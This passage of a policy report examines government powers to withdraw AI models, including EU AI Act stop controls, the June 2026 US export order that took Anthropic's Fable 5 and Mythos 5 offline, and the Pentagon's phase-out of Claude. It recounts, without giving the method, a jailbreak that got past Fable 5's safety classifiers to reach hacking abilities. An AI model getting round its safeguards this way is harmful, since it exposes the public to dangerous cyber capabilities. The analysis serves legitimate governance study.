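The AI Act has no emergency version of Article 93, sets no timetable for the steps before it, and doesn't require developers to build a shutdown mechanism. CSIS, a Washington research organisation, notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) that SB 1047's full-shutdown duty went well beyond anything negotiators had considered for the Act. It also found that EU rules cover more models and a wider range of risks, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any current American state law. The Commission can therefore act against more kinds of harm than the American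 proposals cover, but it will usually act more slowly.

Article 93 also does not require the Commission to find out who depends on a model before asking for its recall. EU finance rules require banks to plan for losing an important technology supplier, but a recall would also affect small firms and clinics that had made no such plans.

Developers' duties under these rules began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before the duties began into compliance. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 yet. Enforcement began too recently to tell whether the Commission is reluctant to use it, since an evaluation may take a long time.

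### A stop control for one system

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients or decides who gets credit. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, bringing it to a halt in a safe state.

The requirement for a safe state adds something the American proposals lack. In a hospital's triage software, a well-designed stop would finish or undo the current update to the list of patients, mark the list as out of date and hand the job to a nurse. Someone at the hospital can use the control immediately, without asking a minister or the model's developer.

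The button stops only that hospital's triage system. The underlying general-purpose model keeps answering requests from other hospitals and from the same hospital's letter-writing software. If the fault is in the model, every other user has to discover it separately or wait for a warning. Staff may also hesitate to press the button if they rely on the software and there are too few of them to rank patients by hand.

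Providers don't have to supply this control yet. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act that summer, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of how people use them, such as for triage or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

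### An American model in a British bank and a German hospital

Suppose an American developer runs a model only on servers in Virginia. A British bank uses the model, through software in a London data centre, to spot suspicious payments, and a German hospital uses it in a triage system. Officials in London and Brussels conclude that the model is dangerous. The table assumes that every power is in force, and its speeds are rough estimates.

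| Power | Who must act | Likely speed | Effect on the bank | Effect on the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of the London data centre under NC12 | The data centre's operator | Minutes or hours | Its payment software stops, along with other tenants' systems | None |
| British order against a risky supplier | The bank | Days, or less in an emergency | It must stop using the model | None |
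| Withdrawal under Article 93 | The American developer | Weeks or months | None, except at branches in the EU | It loses the model |
| Stop control under Article 14 | The hospital's staff | Seconds | None | It loses the triage system only |

Shutting down the data centre is fast, but it stops the bank's software and that of the centre's other customers while the model keeps running in Virginia. The order against the supplier is much more precise, because the bank can keep the rest of its software and switch to another model if it has one ready.

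How much these powers help depends on whom the model endangers. If a hospital's model ranks patients wrongly, withdrawing it from the EU protects them, because the hospital can no longer follow its advice. If criminals outside the EU are using the model to break into hospital networks, withdrawal doesn't stop them, though the hospital still loses access. The hospital might then be less safe if its security staff had been using the same model to look for weaknesses.

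Developers would have little technical trouble obeying an order limited to one market, since they already hold models back from particular places. Smith cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith sees these figures as a warning, because Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and needs the best models quickly to find security flaws before attackers do.

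British and European officials would need help from the developer or the American government to stop the model in Virginia. In the June debate Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was more worried about an American decision that Britain had not asked for. She pointed out that the US government had recently withdrawn foreigners' access to an Anthropic model, and asked how ministers would keep public services from depending on choices made abroad. That day MPs voted 255 to 77 against a proposal for a national strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

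## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The American decision that worried Onwurah was the first known case of a government forcing a developer to withdraw a frontier model that people were already using. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July.

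Anthropic had launched the models on 9 June as two versions of the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for general use. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a question about hacking or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only members of Project Glasswing could use it. The project gives vetted organisations early access to Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they can fix flaws in their software before attackers find them.

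The trouble began when researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also resells its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject, and that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

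Most of the times below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and its fuller account of 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison timed the cut-off by sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it stopped answering, which he described in a blog post with the same title as the statement (2026).

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
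|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | By Anthropic's account, officials give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Fable 5 stops answering Willison |
| 26 June | Commerce lets about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again |
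| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was, and about what officials asked Anthropic to do before they sent the letter.

David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, gave the government's version the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the fault.

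Officials deny that they relied only on Amazon's word. A White House official told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that they had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body.

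Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor, both because of its separate dispute with the Pentagon and because of how it had expanded access to Mythos. Some weeks earlier, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the model. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic says it cut that company off promptly when asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the only reason for it.

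Anthropic's account of that Friday is different. A source at the company told Axios that it got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand, and the government had not objected. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

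In its statement that night, Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. It said it had seen the technique uncover only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. On 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic had by then given the same task to eight other models, and all eight could do it, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

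Despite the tone of the argument, both accounts say that officials asked Anthropic to take the model down before they used the law, and that Anthropic left it up. Withdrawing the model was the only part of "fix it or withdraw it" that Anthropic could have done within 90 minutes, because the company and the government's testers later needed more than two weeks to agree on a fix. However, Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 for the weekend while its engineers examined the evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order.

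Anthropic's comparison is the best public evidence about the jailbreak, although the company designed the test and badly needed that result. The comparison also does not address part of the government's concern. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat because none of them reached the level of Mythos. If the jailbreak could have unlocked Mythos's full abilities, showing that weaker models could find the same minor flaws would offer little reassurance. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no such abilities, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. But Anthropic also reported in its launch announcement that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

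### From foreign nationals to everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the two models anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The letter did not mention American users.

Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A Canadian nurse working in Boston on a temporary visa therefore counted as a foreign user, just as someone in Toronto did, and so did many of Anthropic's own engineers.

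Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. People open an account with an email address and aren't asked their nationality, as the R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation, pointed out. Software that disguises a user's location is cheap, and an American could forward the models' answers to anyone. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have asked business customers to certify which of their staff were American, or checked passports as banks do. But the order took effect at once, so Anthropic shut off access for everyone.

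Lutnick may have wanted the models taken offline. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back that night, having realised that the models would have to come offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). If so, officials used the nationality rule to get a full withdrawal that no AI law let them order directly.

The order was clumsy. It covered foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have been needed to repair the safeguards, a risk Rozenshtein noticed in the first days. It also left out milder measures, such as keeping Fable 5 online but sending every security question to Opus 4.8 until the repair was done.

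### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement starts immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Formally, one department could therefore halt a model in an evening, although Quartz (2026) reports that President Trump personally authorised this restriction.

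Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing this, but it found no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreigner, including those in allied countries.

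The bigger difficulty is whether anything left the country, since the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and the user sees neither. The rules exclude even object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

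Commerce's own advisory opinions also count against it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised that using software remotely is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

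The government could reply in two ways. It could argue that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation, so access may eventually give away much of the technology. But the same could be said of object code, which the rules don't restrict. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggested, that an answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information necessary to build or use something the rules already restrict, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick's letter put the licence requirement on the models, not on particular answers. Rozenshtein thought a ban on all foreign access would need the further justification that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

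Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who would later praise California's proposed emergency powers, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems stronger where ordinary users are concerned. A control on the weights alone would have been much easier to defend, but it would have left every customer connected.

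No court decided the question before the controls ended. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. A week later Commerce withdrew the licence requirement, which gave Legion most of what it had asked for.

Despite the legal doubts, Anthropic complied in less than five hours while saying publicly that the order was wrong, because a company that ignores an export order to test its legality risks prosecution if the order turns out to be lawful. An official with a weak legal case may therefore still be able to keep a model offline until a court acts.

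### How the cut-off reached customers

Anthropic had to end access through its resellers as well as direct access. It asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the Amazon notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant. APIYI (2026), a smaller company that resold Amazon's access, announced its own pause at 10:25 pm, 26 minutes after Willison lost access to the model.

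APIYI's cooperation made little difference, because the error message its customers received came from Amazon's service, which had already stopped responding. When a developer and its main cloud partners cut off access to a model, everyone further down the chain loses it, even if they haven't seen the notice.

Willison had read Anthropic's statement by 9:01 pm and could still use Fable 5, so an attentive customer had about an hour's warning before access ended. Willison then got an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8 instead. A programmer testing a model from his own computer could do that by changing one name in a command.

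The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that sessions already under way began to fail, while new requests quietly went to another model. A quiet switch keeps a service running, but its users may not know that a different model is answering. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to search their internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents for anything that still called the suspended models. It also advised them to check whether customer contracts or industry rules required a review before they moved the work to Opus 4.8.

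A bank that had spent a month testing one model might reasonably want to test its replacement too. In June, few banks could have tested Fable 5 for that long, because only early testers had been able to use it for more than three days.

### What defenders lost

The loudest complaints came from computer security professionals. iTnews reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that more than 80 security executives and experts, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The signers argued that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely so, at finding flaws, so the order took tools from defenders while attackers could use alternatives.

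The NSA was among the users that lost Mythos 5, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). A week before the order, the administration had issued a memorandum requiring that no company be able to disable an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval if national security staff depend on it. The order did not breach that rule, since the government itself was responsible. If the Post's report is right, the NSA lost the model because of controls it had pressed for, which suggests that it could manage without Mythos 5 for a while.

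The protection the public lost is harder to measure. The best figures come from *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer. Firefox engineers had fixed, for a single release of the browser, 271 bugs that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, helped them find. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them.

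Krikorian used these figures to show what defenders stood to lose, but the figures also suggest that an interruption of two or three weeks did limited harm. About 1,500 reported flaws were still waiting for a patch, so many projects already had more flaws than their people could fix. Anthropic said that the order affected none of its other models, so Glasswing members who had kept Mythos Preview could presumably have gone back to it. The loss was probably greatest for teams that were using the new models to write and check patches as well as find flaws.

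CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, argued that the order had hurt defenders more than attackers. Neither CEPA nor Krikorian named an attack that succeeded because the models were offline. Such an attack may still have happened, since a company may take months to discover a break-in and longer to explain it.

### Allied governments

Foreign politicians worried less about the jailbreak than about how easily Washington had acted. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight" (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said a foreign government had switched off the model while British researchers were studying it, companies were testing it and hospitals were piloting it.

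Carns's verbs were accurate, because a hospital that is piloting a model still has its old way of working and can quickly go back to it. The complaint was about what the same decision would do in two years, once the pilot had become the normal system.

This worry predates the order. The European Commission had already proposed measures that month to strengthen Europe's own AI, cloud and chip industries, and Canada had published a strategy promising more control over its technology. The order gave supporters of those plans a real example. It may also have reduced Washington's future leverage a little, because a government that buys from a second supplier after June has less to fear from the next order. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that the lack of any binding process was a large part of the problem. Allies cannot plan around a shutdown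 power if they don't know what would trigger its use.

### How the models came back

Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. A private funding round in May had valued it at $965 billion, and it had since filed to go public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that the risk of the government turning off Anthropic's models at will could stand in the way of the share sale. The government also had reason to settle, since a long ban could have damaged confidence in American AI generally.

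On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick about the order. One of them, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence Commerce had used, whether other models had the same capability, who could restore access and what criteria that person would apply. Any shutdown order raises these basic questions, and officials had not published answers to them before issuing this one.

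The talks were mostly technical. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found the first changes inadequate and asked for more, a US official told Axios. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement still affected some users after the models returned.

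Critical infrastructure was the first to regain access. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and about 100 organisations regained access. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline.

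The same exemption would have been useful on 12 June. The government had approved a list of trusted Mythos users only weeks before. Many were overseas, but officials could have let the American ones keep their access while Anthropic repaired Fable 5. The jailbreak bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, some of which had already been removed from the version Glasswing members were using. Officials may have distrusted the list after the argument over the Korean company. But two weeks is a long time for a power company's security team to wait, and the exemption could have been drafted in advance.

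On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious use, to keep finding and fixing security risks, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's services the next day, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Amazon's cloud too. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government.

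Several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of foreign competition. That is possible, but the official reason was that Anthropic had improved its safeguards. The criticism and the improvements came in the same fortnight, so the case can't show whether pressure from users would have ended the shutdown if the jailbreak had remained unfixed.

### The power Amodei had asked for

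Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model. He wanted qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could use the power if the tests found unacceptable risks, and the law would guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

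Some commentators thought Anthropic had only itself to blame, because it had called its products dangerous so often that the government may have come to believe it. The criticism is partly fair, but Amodei had asked for something quite different from an export-control letter. The first outside finding came from an investor that also sold competing AI services, Anthropic received no written evidence, and Commerce had published no standard for the model to meet. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute.

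A statute might not have produced a gentler result. If Congress had already adopted Amodei's proposal and an independent tester had reported the same jailbreak on 11 June, officials would still have had to decide whether to leave Fable 5 running while experts argued about how serious the jailbreak was. The law could have required written reasons, given Anthropic a deadline longer than 90 minutes and exempted defenders. Each of these would have made a mistaken shutdown less likely or less harmful, but the longer deadline would also have given a real attacker more time.

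### Three days of dependence

Anthropic's response to the order is good evidence that a developer can stop a hosted model quickly. Anthropic cut off Willison's access four hours and 38 minutes after receiving the letter, on a Friday evening, although the model was running on several companies' clouds. Willison tested only one route, so other copies may have stopped somewhat earlier or later. No law had required Anthropic to rehearse a shutdown, and other large developers could probably do something similar if they were willing to obey.

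The order is much weaker evidence that a government would shut down a model on which people depend. Fable 5 was three days old, and Anthropic already planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions on 23 June until the company had more computing capacity, so subscribers had reason not to rely on it for work. Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that counts those who could use it rather than those who would have had to stop work without it.

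Users also had an unusually good fallback in Opus 4.8, which came from the same company, ran on the same services and was already answering the questions that Fable 5's classifiers had blocked. Anthropic had advertised Fable 5's lead as largest on long, complex tasks, so a programmer halfway through one would have noticed the difference. But most people could return to the model they had been using the week before.

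Suppose instead that the same jailbreak had appeared in June 2027 and worked on every current Claude model, and that the letter had named them all. GitHub would have had to remove Claude from Copilot completely. Hospitals that had finished their pilots might have had no approved replacement, and the officials drafting the letter would have been hearing from health departments as well as security experts. Lutnick might still have signed it, but the events of 2026 are little evidence either way.

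Officials can avoid that choice by acting before a model has users. On the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI said it would limit three new GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at first, after talks with the government. The June executive order had made early government review voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. Holding back a new model still costs the developer sales and delays any benefits, but it doesn't force users such as hospitals to find a replacement overnight.

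## Withdrawing AI from people who already rely on it

Two other withdrawals affected people who already depended on a model. In 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude models, which the armed forces had built into their classified systems. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, where some people had been talking to it every day for more than a year.

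Neither case was a safety shutdown. The government was leaving a supplier after a dispute over contract terms, and OpenAI was replacing an old product with a new one. Both could choose their own pace, but an official facing a dangerous model may not have that choice. The cases are still useful evidence of how long it takes people to leave a model and who manages to object.

### Why the Pentagon dropped Claude

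The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes a later court opinion at length, dates the dispute to January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

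In a statement carried by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon argued that a supplier inserts itself into the chain of command and endangers troops when it restricts lawful uses of a critical tool. Amodei replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no say in operational decisions.

The Pentagon also worried that Anthropic might interfere with Claude. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that the company could alter the model's guardrails and weights. He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, and took this as a reason to worry that Anthropic might "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and said it had no back door or remote kill switch.

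The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is awkward for supporters of shutdown mandates. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies like Anthropic to keep the ability to stop their models, but the Pentagon treated the chance that Anthropic might stop one as a reason to drop the company. A military buyer might prefer a switch that only its own government could order a company to use, but the company's engineers would still operate it.

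### Six months that became seven

On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to "immediately cease all use" of Anthropic's technology, but gave them six months to phase out existing deployments, according to *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, a guide by the law firm Taft. The same day Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he was labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets his department exclude a supplier whose product someone might tamper with. CEPA notes that no American company had received the label before.

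Hegseth's announcement barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. The Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts (Breaking Defense, *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026).

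The deadline for removing Claude then moved twice.

| Date in 2026 | Instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth's announcement | 27 August |
| 6 March | First memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies's second memo | 29 September |
| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to its contractors | 1 September |

CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* first reported the March memo, which called Claude an unacceptable supply chain risk. The April memo was almost identical but left out those words, possibly because a California judge had blocked one of the government's two designations a week earlier. Davies restarted the 180-day period from the new date, which gave everyone almost four more weeks.

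Passing the order down took much of that time. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own instruction, which was less than a page long. In a July notice, the research laboratory asked contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but one that learned of the deadline from this notice had 23 days to search its systems and 54 days to clear them, compared with the 180 days the Pentagon had given itself.

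The search could be difficult, because a contractor might use an invoice-checking program without knowing that it sends text to Claude. Breaking Defense observed that even making an accurate inventory could be complex, and that some companies depended on the code they now had to remove.

### Claude in the Iran war

Claude was hard to remove quickly because the Pentagon had few alternatives. Until shortly before the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the department's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Staff also liked Claude Gov, its government version, because it was easy to use.

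The most sensitive known use of Claude was in the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Maven combines large amounts of classified data to help the military identify and prioritize targets. Capital Brief, citing sources who spoke to The Washington Post, reported that Claude remained a key part of the American campaign in Iran through Maven, despite the ban. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a similar report from CBS News on 5 March, six days after Trump's order.

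These reports rest on unnamed sources, but they are easy to believe because the order allowed existing uses to continue for six months. If they are right, Pentagon staff were using Claude to help choose targets in the same week that the Pentagon declared it a national security risk.

Officials may not have believed Claude was dangerous. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Rita Lin, the California judge, noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, and found this inconsistent with "a genuine fear" of sabotage. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos 5 in June, when the department was three months into removing Anthropic's products.

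Officials may also have believed the risk was real and decided that losing Maven's AI during a war would be worse. Both explanations could be true, and in either case the Pentagon had the authority to stop using Claude that night and chose not to.

Anthropic helped keep the model running. In Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose their tools, and that the company had discussed a smooth transition with the Pentagon. An angrier supplier might have refused to maintain the model or answer technical questions. A customer replacing a model because of a dangerous fault could get the same help from its developer, but could not be as comfortable using the model for another six months.

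### What replaced it

Putting a different model on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, while retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer. An analyst who has used a model for a year knows roughly which questions it answers badly and how to word a request. The analyst has to relearn this for a new model, and may trust it too much or too little in the meantime.

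Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models by 10 September. He said that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The replacements included OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either.

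In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

The claim that Claude was replaced is credible, since Palantir would know which model its own product uses. The claim that nothing was lost is less credible, because Michael had written the case for dropping Claude and Palantir has good reason to reassure Maven's customers. Neither gave figures comparing the accuracy or speed of the work before and after the change, and neither account shows whether every contractor found every hidden use by the deadline.

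One official at the conference where Michael spoke said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official mainly blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI tools, where staff couldn't build agents or connect a model to their email. Putting Claude back on the platform would not have removed those limits, so the time difference is a poor measure of what the department had lost.

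Michael acknowledged that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because another company might overtake its developer at any time. The seven months therefore include the time the department needed to bring in and get used to alternatives it could have had ready. If a second model had already been approved and in regular use, most of the work might have moved to it in weeks.

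### Where the courts have left the ban

The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts (Anthropic, 2026, appeal brief). In California, Judge Lin provisionally blocked one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August, finding that the government had punished the company for criticising it. Her final order also blocked the instruction to all federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stressed that the order left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier.

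The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined in April to suspend the other designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The majority read the law as covering anyone able to manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended, whatever their motive. Anthropic's statement that it had no kill switch did not change the majority's view, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military could not use AI "trapped in amber". This reasoning applies to any customer with its own copy of a model, because the customer still depends on the developer for new versions even if the developer cannot turn that copy off.

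Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law targeted deliberate, deceptive sabotage and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The court also accepted that when the government needs to act fast, it can exclude a supplier first and hear its objections afterwards. A California shutdown law might allow the same. It's a little odd that the Pentagon claimed urgency and then gave itself 180 days to remove the product, but a ban on new uses can be urgent even if existing uses have to be phased out slowly.

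As a result, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude and exclude it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Civilian agencies are under no such ban while Lin's order stands. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and the appeals could last for years.

The administration seems divided over what it wants. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic after comments by Commerce Secretary Lutnick (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Rozenshtein records that when Lutnick's department restricted Fable 5 in June, Hegseth wrote that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have removed Anthropic.

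The lawsuits changed very little for the people using Claude. Nearly all of them had moved to another model by the time the appeals court ruled, and a victory for Anthropic would have meant switching back.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT the same day. Most users had no warning. GPT-5 now answered them, even in conversations they had begun with GPT-4o. GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's separate service for software developers.

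Many users complained when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, although OpenAI considered it a better model and it was more capable by most tests. Some had treated GPT-4o as a friend or confidant and found its successor cold. Others had practical reasons. One novelist, for example, had spent months adjusting instructions to get a particular style of dialogue. On the first day, GPT-5 also seemed less capable than it was, because the software meant to choose the right version for each question was not working properly.

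Protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign and found both emotional attachment to GPT-4o and dependence on it for work. Lai also concluded that the loss of choice helped turn private disappointment into collective protest. If OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default but left GPT-4o in the menu, many of them would probably have complained and switched back.

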